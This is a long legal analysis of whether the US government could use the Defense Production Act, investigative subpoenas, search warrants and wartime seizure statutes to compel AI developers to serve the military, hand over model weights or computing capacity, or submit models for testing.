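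Baker's reading is more convincing for a demand that would change what a company does. A car maker is unlikely to avoid an order for a slightly different truck by calling it a new product. A company has a stronger objection to an order to develop something it has deliberately chosen not to make, but the Act gives no standard for separating the two cases. Disputes over AI models include both kinds of demand, and some that fall in between.

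### Faster access to the existing model

The government is in a strong legal position if it only wants to get the same product as everyone else sooner. A developer with too few chips would have to serve the Pentagon's requests before those of its commercial customers. Rozenshtein calls this use of Title I well established. The Pentagon regularly relies on it, including for software and IT services, and nobody disputed it in February.

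The government could also use the Act to make a developer with no military customers serve the military. The developer already sells access to its model, the Pentagon is prepared to pay for it, and the president may choose any supplier capable of the work. It would be hard to argue that the Army wants a different product just because soldiers would ask the model about military matters such as convoys.

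However, an order of this kind would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. It would have put the government ahead of other customers, but the government would still have been buying on Anthropic's regular terms, which contained the two prohibitions. The rule against discriminating between rated and unrated orders protects the government from worse terms than comparable customers get, but does not entitle it to better ones.

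### The same model without the contract limits

In February, the government was most likely demanding the same Claude under a contract without the two prohibitions. Its best argument is that removing them would not change the product. The model's weights and abilities would stay the same, and the Pentagon would be buying an existing service on new terms.

The government could make that argument under the priority power, but the Commerce Department would have to override the developer's right to insist on its regular terms. The allocation power looks more promising because the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary, and one condition could be that the developer imposes no limits of its own on lawful military use. A government lawyer would add that Congress can hardly have meant to let each supplier decide which military operations may use its products.

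Anthropic would probably have replied that its limits are part of the service it sells. It doesn't offer Claude to any customer without them, so the Pentagon would be asking for a service the company does not perform. Bullock thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is open, but says the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government.

That is a fair reading of the clause by itself, but the rest of the scheme is better for the developer. Under the policy in Part 700, the government may use allocation only when the priority power cannot secure enough of something for national defence, or when relying on priority would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. During the Korean War officials used allocation to divide scarce metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. In February the Pentagon objected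 to the terms on which it could use Claude, not to the amount it was getting.

Commerce could try to change the policy, but section 4511(d) requires agencies to set their standards and procedures for priorities and allocations through the ordinary rulemaking process. The department would normally have to publish a proposal and take public comments, which it could hardly finish in three days. The compelled-acceptance power is also a weak basis for rewriting a developer's terms. Congress granted it "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and new terms would not move the Pentagon ahead of other customers.

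Judges also have very little precedent to follow. Baker found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. He suspects that its broad wording is the kind that government lawyers slip into bills when nobody is paying attention. A court could uphold an order to drop the limits, particularly during a war, but the government would be asking it to extend a power over shortages to a dispute about permitted uses.

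Safeguards outside the contract raise the same issue. If the developer runs a separate filter that blocks requests about weapons, an order to switch it off would not change the model's weights, and the government would call the order another change of terms. That argument would be harder to make if the filter were part of every customer's service.

### A retrained model

An order to train the refusals out of Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model has different weights and behaves differently, so it looks much more like a new product. The Act's "services" include the development of a critical technology item, so the government could argue that they cover retraining a model, which is a kind of development. But the same reasoning would let the president direct almost any technology company to carry out almost any research that he connected with defence.

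Rozenshtein expects the major questions doctrine to count against such a reading, although only three justices relied on that doctrine in the tariff case. A developer might have more success with Baker's simpler argument that Congress did not clearly require companies to supply new products.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, ruling that it sought an authority Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that helps courts carry out powers they already have. The Defense Production Act explicitly authorizes the government to compel companies, so the government would have a stronger legal position than the FBI did. Rozenshtein still thinks that judges might balk at making a company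 build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

The answer could depend on the particular model. The developer may already have made the less restricted version that the Pentagon wants, for use by government testers. The government would then say that it was ordering a finished item. The developer would reply that it lends such versions out for safety tests and has never supplied one for operations. It might also refuse the order, arguing that it keeps these versions for its own use. A court would have to decide whether letting a testing agency use a model counts as filling an order for it.

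If the developer has no version of the model without the refusals, the practical problems are worse. A rated order needs a specific delivery date, and the developer might not know when, or whether, it could remove the refusals without damaging the model, but it would still have to propose a date. Engineers who objected to the work could resign. The developer would probably also argue that forcing it to retrain its model violates its free-speech rights, a question courts have not settled.

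### A copy of the weights

The Army might prefer to run the model itself, on a network that the developer cannot see or switch off. It would need the weights to do that. A lawyer drafting the order would rely on the Act's broad definition of "materials" and point out that the weights already exist. Handing over a copy also takes far less work than retraining.

The exceptions in Part 700 are an obstacle to ordering a developer to hand over its model weights. A developer that sells access over the internet and has never supplied its weights to a customer can argue that they are an item it does not supply, or that it makes them only for its own use. The second ground fits model weights well, though its drafters surely had machine tools or chemicals in mind. The developer's position is weaker if it already installs its model on customers' servers. The government would then be ordering something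 the company sells, and the dispute would be about the terms, such as whether the Army could make further copies of the files or alter them.

The allocation power is a poor fit for weights. Officials allocate a material when it is in short supply, and a file that anybody can copy with almost no effort never runs short. The developer is protecting its exclusive hold on the weights, which has little to do with managing shortages. A government lawyer could correctly answer that the statute itself mentions scarcity only for control of the civilian market. That is the best reply available, but to accept it, a court would have to ignore both the department's own rules and how officials have used the power.

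The Act's history also counts against the government. The original 1950 Act had a separate title for taking property, Title II, which lapsed at the end of June 1953, according to a note to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950). Title II would have been largely unnecessary if "allocate" already allowed officials to take what they needed from its owner. A developer would argue that the president was reviving a power that Congress had let expire. A judge who agreed could put the order in the weakest of Jackson's three groups from the steel case, where the president acts against the will of Congress.

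The government would have a stronger legal case if it ordered a developer to grant a limited licence to run an existing model on a classified system, at a fair price and with protections against leaks, because that would at least resemble a purchase. An order to hand over the newest weights for any use is close to a seizure, and Title I is weak authority for a seizure.

### Computing capacity

Suppose that a war creates a sudden need to run AI models on drone footage, and the military's own data centres are full. The military could place rated orders with cloud companies for the capacity. If that were not enough, the Commerce Department could use its allocation power. Allocation would suit the problem here, because chips that are busy with one customer's work cannot do another's, so capacity can run short. The statute's wording would also allow it, because it names both services and facilities.

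Part 700 provides for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside would require a cloud company to reserve capacity, say a fifth of its most advanced chips, for future rated orders. A directive could make it stop using the chips for one purpose and use them for another. An allotment would cap the capacity available for a particular use. An order to a cloud company could postpone the next training run of an AI developer that relies on its chips, even if the order didn't name the developer.

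The department would have to plan the measure and explain why priority orders were not enough. It would also have to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, without making any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that took chips from one developer's data centres but not its rivals' could be challenged on that ground, especially if the developer had just refused another Pentagon request.

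The president would also need the findings in section 4511(b) if the order controlled general distribution. Reserving a share of a few data centres for the military does not seem to go that far, but a nationwide scheme for deciding which companies could train models would. The government might argue to the cloud companies that (b) does not apply because it mentions only a "material" and computing is a service. Executive Order 13603 and Trump's pandemic order of March 2020 take the more cautious view and treat services that go with a material as part of it.

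In a war, the president's findings about chips would probably survive in court, since judges defer to the president on such facts. But obtaining computing capacity would not give the Pentagon a model. If it had no good model of its own to run on the machines, it would still need a contract with a developer, and that contract would include the developer's terms.

### When the Act expires

Title I expires on a fixed date, along with most of the rest of the Act, under the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*. Congress has lately been extending that date a few months at a time, from 30 September 2025 to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of the stopgap spending law for 2027, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves it to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's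 TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

Government funding runs out on the same day. When lawmakers returned from Thanksgiving on 30 November, they had not agreed on the next funding bill, and some Democrats wanted to withhold their votes unless it restricted spending on the war with Iran (CBS News, *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). The White House budget office has asked for another stopgap to 31 March 2027 (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). Funding the agencies would not by itself extend Title I. The September law needed a separate section for the Act, and the next one would need something similar. Congress could also use the annual defence bill, as it did in December 2025, but it had not yet finished this year's bill.

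Four sections of the Act have no expiry date. They limit what the government may do under the Act without further authority from Congress (it may not impose wage or price controls, for example), shield companies that comply with orders, allow voluntary agreements among competitors, and provide for the review of foreign investments. A 1975 law separately preserves a power over materials and services needed to maximise domestic energy supplies. None of these provisions would let a president order a developer to serve the Pentagon. If the Act lapsed, however, a developer would still be bound by contracts it had already entered into under the Act, because the termination section preserves them.

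H.R. 7688 would extend the Act until 30 September 2031 but limit the priority power to national emergencies declared by the president, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. A proposed amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2026) would have added an overhaul of the Act to the defence bill and raised the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000.

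If H.R. 7688 had been law in February, Hegseth could not have relied on the Pentagon's ordinary needs to justify an order to Anthropic. The president would first have had to declare a national emergency that the order would address. The president can declare one without a vote in Congress, so he could still use Title I under the bill, though a developer would have another argument to make in court.

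## Could the government compel information and testing access?

Government testers need to find out what a model can do, and they may not need the model after that. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a separate power for gathering information, is the only part of the Act that a president has used on AI developers. It gives officials a good legal basis for demanding reports about a model, but a weaker one for testing it themselves.

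### What section 705 allows

The text is in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. "By regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", the president may:

- Obtain information and require reports. Example: a developer lists the models it is training and the computing power each one uses.
- Require a company to keep records. Example: the developer saves the results of its safety tests.
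- Inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". Example: officials visit a data centre to check who can reach the weights.
- Take sworn testimony. Example: the developer's head of security answers questions about an attempted theft.

The president has wide discretion over what to ask, but every demand must serve the enforcement or administration of the Act. In 2003 Congress specified that this includes studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security does these studies for the armed forces and other agencies, mostly through surveys. In November 2026, for example, the bureau and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

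Before officials make a demand, someone with authority must define its scope and purpose. The government must also make sure that no federal agency or other responsible body already has adequate and authoritative data. A developer whose model CAISI has tested by agreement could therefore argue that the government already has such data. Officials would reply that the earlier tests covered an older version or a different danger.

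If a company ignores a subpoena, a court can order it to testify or produce documents, and punish it for contempt if it still refuses. Wilful disobedience is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as under Title I.

If the company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose what they learn unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year. But the rule does not restrict how officials use the information, and it does not mention sharing between agencies. Until 1992 a separate paragraph did forbid such sharing, with a few exceptions, for information that the Office of Price Stabilization had collected during the Korean War. A government lawyer could cite that paragraph as evidence that Congress knew how to keep information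 inside one agency and chose not to do so in general. If that argument is right, the Commerce Department could pass trade secrets that a developer reports to it on to the National Security Agency.

Section 705 expires with Title I, yet its text entitles the president to information for two years after the Act lapses. These provisions are hard to reconcile. The most natural reading is that officials could keep investigating what companies did while the Act was in force. A new study of AI developers would be harder to justify, because little of the Act would be left to administer.

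### Whether a test is an inspection

No court has decided whether section 705 would let the bureau force a developer to give it a month to test whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks.

The bureau's lawyers would first argue that model weights are "property", which a developer that claims them as a trade secret could hardly deny. They would then argue that inspecting a model includes giving it tasks, just as inspecting a boiler includes putting it under pressure, because reading the weights would tell an inspector almost nothing about what the model can do. The studies that Congress approved in 2003 are also meant to assess the "capabilities" of American industry, and testing a model would measure one of them.

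The developer would answer that an inspector examines what is already there, whereas a test makes the model produce something new. A test also uses the developer's chips and staff, so it resembles the compulsory service that Title I covers. Section 705 provides only for inspection, while the federal rule on evidence in civil lawsuits allows a party to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" an opponent's documents and objects. That list suggests that lawyers do not ordinarily take "inspect" to include testing.

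The developer could make a smaller argument from the enforcement provisions. Section 705's subpoena provision lets a court order testimony and documents but does not mention inspections. To enforce an inspection, the government would have to rely on the next section, which lets a court order compliance with any provision of the Act.

Both readings are reasonable, and the outcome may depend on how much the bureau demands. A judge could well accept a few days of ordinary queries as a modern form of inspection if they were run on the developer's machines with its staff watching. Testing a version without safeguards is harder to defend if the developer would have to make it first, because officials can inspect only property that exists. Moving the weights to a government data centre is not inspection in any ordinary sense. Section 705 mentions certified copies, but as an option for a company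 that does not want to send its original records elsewhere.

Officials might get most of what they want without access to the model by requiring the developer to report its own test results. They would have to rely on the developer's testers, but lying to a federal agency is a crime.

### Biden's reporting rule

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software flaws to exploit.

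The order used computing power to decide who had to report. It set these thresholds, which the department could update:

- 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train a model.
- 10²³ operations if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.
- 10²⁰ operations per second, as a theoretical maximum, for a computing cluster with fast internal connections.

A cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model at the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so training would take longer.

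Developers had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. The order did not require them to hand over the weights or to let government testers use the models.

The bureau sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, less than three months after Biden signed the order. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies above the thresholds to notify the bureau every quarter of the training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies were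 above the thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

The bureau had to connect these demands to the purposes of the Act. It reasoned that makers of aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could supply advanced models, how reliable the models were and whether an enemy could sabotage them. The government also wanted to know about the models' dangerous abilities, so that the defence industry could prepare for enemies using such models to make weapons.

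Most of this is an ordinary study of suppliers. The last reason is weaker, because a model's usefulness to terrorists has little bearing on whether American industry can equip the armed forces. The bureau answered that the government might need to invest in defences. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would justify collecting information about almost any dangerous technology.

Critics objected that Biden was using a law about production to regulate a technology. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, traced his order to broader concerns about "societal harms", including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, which have little to do with military supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security helped the critics' case by calling the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which is a safety regulator's rationale.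 The proposed rule also differed from a normal survey because it had no end date and let the bureau add questions on any national security risk.

The government had a good defense of the rule as long as it was only collecting answers. Section 705 mentions reports without limiting how often officials may require them, and the rule would not have stopped anyone from training or releasing a model. Officials would have needed another source of authority to use the answers to decide which models a company could release.

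No court ruled on these objections. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized its rule. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could restart the reports about as quickly as Biden began them.

### The right to see a judge first

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. Operators who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The five-justice majority held that the ordinance was unconstitutional because it gave operators no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing it.

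The government can easily comply with this rule. An agency can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, and the company can then ask a judge to cancel or narrow it. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the agency will usually win if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. The *Patel* majority added that officers who suspect tampering can guard the records until the hearing.

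Demands for reports and documents under section 705 therefore raise little legal difficulty, but a surprise visit to a data centre would raise more. The Act makes wilful refusal a crime without providing for a hearing first. A court would probably read a right to a hearing into the statute, or officials could avoid the problem by getting an administrative warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, the Supreme Court held that an agency can get such a warrant without suspecting a crime if it chose the business under a neutral plan. The Commerce Department would struggle to show that it had used a neutral plan if it had picked out one developer during a contract dispute.

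Businesses in closely regulated industries have less Fourth Amendment protection, because their owners know to expect inspections. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although governments have regulated innkeepers for centuries. Frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation. If Congress enacted detailed safety rules with regular inspections, the government would have a better case for treating AI developers as closely regulated, like gun dealers.

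### Subpoenas and trade commission orders

Other government bodies can also demand information from a developer, and each may use it only for certain purposes.

| Tool | What it can obtain | What the government may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order for a special report | Written answers about a company's business, without any suspicion of wrongdoing | Study an industry and publish findings, but not trade secrets |
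| FTC civil investigative demand | Documents, electronic files, objects, written answers and testimony about a possible unfair or deceptive practice | Bring a case, or share the material with other law enforcement agencies in confidence |
| Congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony on a subject on which Congress could legislate | Write laws, question witnesses in public and publish the material |
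| Grand jury subpoena | Documents, data, objects and testimony about a possible federal crime | Decide whether to bring charges, and prosecute |
| Search warrant | Items or data that a judge has probable cause to link to a crime | Examine them for evidence and use that evidence at trial |

In January 2024 the FTC ordered special reports from Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on their investments and partnerships, and its staff published a study a year later. If the commission suspected that a developer had lied to customers about safety, it could issue an investigative demand for more detailed material, such as test results, complaints and internal messages. The power to demand electronic files might even cover the model's weights, but investigators would have to explain why they needed them when they could study the model's answers instead. The commission has also made companies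 delete models built on improperly obtained data, as with the photo app Everalbum in 2021, but it could not pass a model to the Pentagon for military use.

Of the government bodies that can compel information, congressional committees are the least bound by confidentiality. Trade secret law does not prevent a committee from publishing what it receives, so developers usually negotiate what they will hand over and who may read it. Committees have more trouble enforcing their subpoenas. Defying one is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it may not do so under an administration friendly to the company. Either chamber can also ask a court to order compliance, but this tends to be slow.

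Grand juries work in secret, and prosecutors may not use them simply to collect information for other agencies. As an exception, prosecutors may share foreign intelligence with military and intelligence officials. That would include evidence that Chinese agents had tried to steal a developer's weights, but the weights themselves would not count as foreign intelligence.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a demand that officials made in bad faith. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, the Supreme Court gave the example of a summons meant to pressure someone into settling a separate dispute. A developer subpoenaed days after refusing new contract terms would cite that example, but it would need evidence of the officials' motive beyond suspicious timing.

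### Copying the weights as evidence

A search warrant is the most likely way for the government to obtain a copy of a model's weights without a new law, but it is available only in a criminal investigation. Suppose a model has broken into a hospital's computers, and prosecutors suspect that the developer's executives ignored warnings. They would have to convince a judge that the weights probably contain evidence of a crime, and describe exactly what agents would take. They could argue that experts need to run the model to see whether it would repeat the attack.

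Agents could serve the warrant on a cloud company that stored the files. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court held that police may search the premises of someone they do not suspect if the evidence is there. Federal criminal procedure also lets agents copy electronic data and examine it later. The developer can ask a judge to order the data returned, but normally only after the search.

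Prosecutors could test their copy for the evidence described in the warrant and present the results in court. The warrant would not entitle the military to run the model in cyber operations. Judges have not settled how long investigators may keep copied data or whether they may search it again for another purpose. In *United States v. Ganias*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 2014 that investigators had acted unlawfully when they kept copies of an accountant's hard drives for more than two years and then searched them for evidence of a different crime. The full court overturned that ruling in 2016 because the investigators had relied in good faith on a second warrant, and it did not decide whether keeping the copies was lawful.

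A developer would therefore want the judge to set conditions at the start, such as where agents may store the weights, who may run them and when they must be deleted. But the developer may not know about the warrant until agents arrive, so the prosecutors or the judge would have to think of these conditions themselves.

### Testing by agreement

Officials have mostly avoided these legal questions by asking developers for access. Under agreements from 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. In May 2026, CAISI reached agreements with three more companies.

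An agreement with the developer can give testers more access than section 705 probably could, including access to a version of the model without safeguards. The Fourth Amendment is not an obstacle because the developer consents. But a developer can refuse to sign, or stop cooperating when it expects a bad result.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 kept testing voluntary. An earlier outline would have asked for 90 days with each model instead of 30, according to Defense One (2026), but the White House dropped it after companies complained of overregulation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interpreted the shorter period and the order's disclaimer of licensing to mean that the administration wanted to see advanced models without having to approve them.

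The order directed agencies to develop a classified set of tests by 1 August to determine which models are capable enough in cyberattack and defence to count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, if the definition was too narrow or if 30 days was too short. It also pointed out that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would be an attractive target for hackers.

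The disclaimer of licensing gives developers limited protection. Trump can withdraw it with another order, as he revoked Biden's order. It also doesn't rule out compulsory reports, which are not licences, so the Commerce Department could probably demand them under section 705 while the disclaimer is in force.

Secrecy would also make the August framework harder to enforce, because federal law generally prevents an agency from holding people to a rule it should have published, unless they actually knew about it. Developers that join would know the terms, so secrecy is more of a problem for developers still deciding whether to join and for outsiders who want to judge the quality of the tests.

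The White House accord of 29 September may have legal consequences even though it is voluntary. If a company publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, the FTC could investigate whether it had deceived its customers. If the audit went ahead, the FTC or a congressional committee could demand the auditor's report from the company. A developer that agrees to more testing creates more records that the government can compel it to hand over.

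### Bills that would make access compulsory

Congress could replace these agreements with a legal duty. The bill that goes furthest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department the materials it needed, which could include code, training data and weights.

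Under the bill, a developer that did not comply could not release its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it released it anyway, compared with a maximum fine of $10,000 under section 705. The bill would also settle the argument over what counts as an inspection, because it provides for testing and explicitly mentions weights. Whether the government would have to pay for a copy is a separate constitutional question.

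Other proposals would require less. Restrepo (2026) suggested in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The Act's sponsor wants to expand incident reporting. Officials would learn from the reports what had gone wrong, but the reports alone would not let government testers use a model before its release. Gottheimer's bill would provide that access through the National Security Agency.

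Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 is closer to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, it would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check the safeguards before release. Because the framework is an outline rather than a bill, it leaves open whether "access" could include a copy of the weights.

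None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Senate left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

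Democrats won both chambers in the 3 November elections. They will take over the committees when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and Cantwell is well placed to chair the Senate Commerce Committee again. Any bill not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Trump could veto a bill that made testing compulsory. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Democrats had at least 259 and 56, so they would need roughly 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican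 senators.

Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. After the election, Senator Ed Markey suggested that Democrats would issue many of them. It is less clear which committee would subpoena AI developers. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

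## Could the government take weights or data centres in a war or emergency?

An army that wants to run a frontier model on its own terms needs either a copy of the weights or control of the machines that run them. No statute now in force clearly lets a president requisition a model's weights in peacetime. Several older laws, most of which apply only in wartime, let a president take over industrial sites, and they fit a data centre better than they fit the weights stored there.

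Two cases help compare these laws. In one, officials copy the weights of a developer whose owners, staff and customers are all American. In the other, the government takes over a data centre that runs the developer's model and operates the data centre for the armed forces.

### The power that Congress let lapse

Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 would have been the natural tool for either case. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act* summarises it as a power to requisition "materials, property, and facilities for national defense". The president first had to find that the national defence needed the property, that the need was too urgent to wait for another source, and that he had tried every other way of getting it on fair terms. He could then take the property, or only the use of it, in return for just compensation, whether or not the country was at war.

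If a developer had refused to license its model to the military at any price, the last of these findings would have been easy to make. A government lawyer would still have had to argue that model weights were "materials" or "supplies", but the power to take only the use of something suits weights, because the owner can keep using them too.

Title II lapsed on 30 June 1953. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, told a House subcommittee that Congress ended the president's control of consumer credit the same day and had let his powers over prices, wages and labour disputes lapse two months earlier. Congress has not replaced Title II with a power that covers property in general and applies in peacetime.

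An older power is also no longer in force. An act of October 1940 let the president requisition certain military and naval materials whose export the law had prohibited or curtailed, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix—War and National Defense*. If the act still applied, the government could restrict the export of a model and then argue that this made the model eligible for requisition.

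Congress kept some narrow requisition powers. In a declared national emergency, the secretary of transportation may take any ship that belongs to American citizens, under the U.S. Code's *Requisition or purchase of vessels in time of emergency*. The president could also take over a dam that powers a data centre more easily than the data centre itself, because another section of the Code lets him take over federally licensed hydroelectric projects to make explosives or for "any other purpose involving the safety of the United States". He must pay the owner on the basis of a reasonable peacetime profit.

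### What declaring an emergency unlocks

A president can declare a national emergency on his own under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The declaration only activates provisions that Congress has written into other statutes, and he has to name the ones he means to use. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it.

The main statutes that might reach an AI developer have different triggers:

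| Statute | Trigger | What the government may take or control | From whom | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | A finding that national security needs prompt delivery | Articles or materials; on refusal, a plant, mine or other facility | Any company able to produce them | Fair and just compensation; rental for a facility |
| Industrial mobilisation statute | War, or imminent war | Products or materials; on refusal, a manufacturing plant | Any person or manufacturing industry | Fair and just compensation; rental for a plant |
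| Naval procurement law of 1917 | War | Ships, war material and factories | Any person | Just compensation, half of the president's figure at once if the owner disputes it |
| Communications Act, section 706(c) | War, threat of war or another proclaimed emergency | Radio stations and certain devices | Their owners | Just compensation for use or control |
| Communications Act, section 706(d) | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Facilities for wire communication | Their owners | Just compensation for use or control |
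| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Control of property in which a foreigner has an interest | Anyone under US jurisdiction | No rule in the act |
| The same act's confiscation clause | Armed hostilities or a foreign attack | Property of foreigners who took part | Those foreigners | No rule in the clause |
| Trading with the Enemy Act, section 5(b) | War | Property of any foreign country or national | Its foreign owners | No rule in the section |

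A declared emergency would let the president use the radio provision and the economic powers act, but not the statutes that require a war.

Congress has not declared war since June 1942, so the reach of powers limited to "time of war" depends on whether the phrase includes undeclared wars. The precedents are mixed. In 1968 the highest US military court treated Vietnam as a time of war only for the time limit on prosecuting deserters and absentees, and in 1970 it held that civilians could face a court-martial "in time of war" only if Congress had declared one. Truman seized the railways in August 1950, during the undeclared Korean War, under a law that applied in time of war. However, the formal state of war with Germany and Japan had not yet ended, which makes the seizure weaker support for a president using such powers in an undeclared war.

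If a court accepted the broader meaning, the war with Iran might be enough to activate these laws. The developer's best argument would be that courts should read a power to seize private property at home more narrowly than a rule about deadlines for prosecutors. The industrial mobilisation statute partly avoids the problem because it also applies when war is "imminent". It does not define "imminent" or require a proclamation.

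### An order that leads to seizure

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act is the most useful of these laws to a president in peacetime. It is one of the statutes that Truman passed over in the steel dispute, and it remains in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. It works in two steps:

1. Order. The president finds that national security requires prompt delivery of articles or materials that Congress has authorised the government to procure exclusively for the armed forces (or for the former Atomic Energy Commission). An agency then places an order with a company that can produce them, and tells the company that the order comes under section 18.
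2. Seizure. If the company refuses the order, misses the deadline or supplies the wrong kind or quality, the president may immediately take possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and operate it to produce what the government needs.

A company officer who wilfully refuses to give the order priority or to fill it also risks up to three years in prison.

Section 18 has an advantage for the government over Title I of the Defense Production Act. Under the Commerce Department's Title I rules, a developer can normally reject an order for something it does not supply. Under section 18, the president need only determine that a facility "can be readily converted" to producing or furnishing the articles. A developer that has never given a customer its weights would have difficulty arguing that it could not copy them onto a government drive.

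For any order worth more than $25 million, the president must notify the House and Senate armed services committees and wait through 60 days of continuous session of Congress, during which either house may disapprove the order. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot veto executive action, so a disapproval would probably have no legal force. A court might still enforce the notice and waiting requirements, or it might strike down the power over large orders because Congress would not have granted it without the veto.

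This rule matters because frontier models are expensive. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with leading developers were each worth up to $200 million, and a permanent copy of the newest weights would presumably cost more. The wait could be much longer than two months, because days in long recesses do not count and a final adjournment breaks the session. If the president notified the committees in December 2026, the count would presumably have to restart after the new Congress met in January.

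The harder question about copying the weights is whether they are "articles or materials". In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things, and so did not include digital models of teeth that a company in Pakistan had transmitted to Texas. A developer could make almost the same argument about section 18, because Congress wrote it in 1948, long before companies sold software by transmitting it.

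The government could try to avoid the ruling by ordering hard drives with the weights on them. In *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), a patent case, the Supreme Court distinguished software in the abstract from a copy on a disc, which it accepted as a physical component. A drive containing weights is an article. The developer would reply that the government wants the numbers and not the drive, and that Congress has used words such as "technical information" when it wanted to cover knowledge. The government's argument has a fair chance because it relies on the Supreme Court's distinction, though it would make a very broad seizure power depend on whether the weights are supplied on a drive.

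A data centre is a "facility" in ordinary English. But Section 18 allows officials to operate a seized facility for the production of "articles or materials", and a data centre used to answer soldiers' questions provides a service. Congress added services to the Defense Production Act in 1991 but not to Section 18. The facility must also belong to the company that refused the order. If the developer rents its machines from a cloud company, the developer's refusal does not entitle the government to take the cloud company's building.

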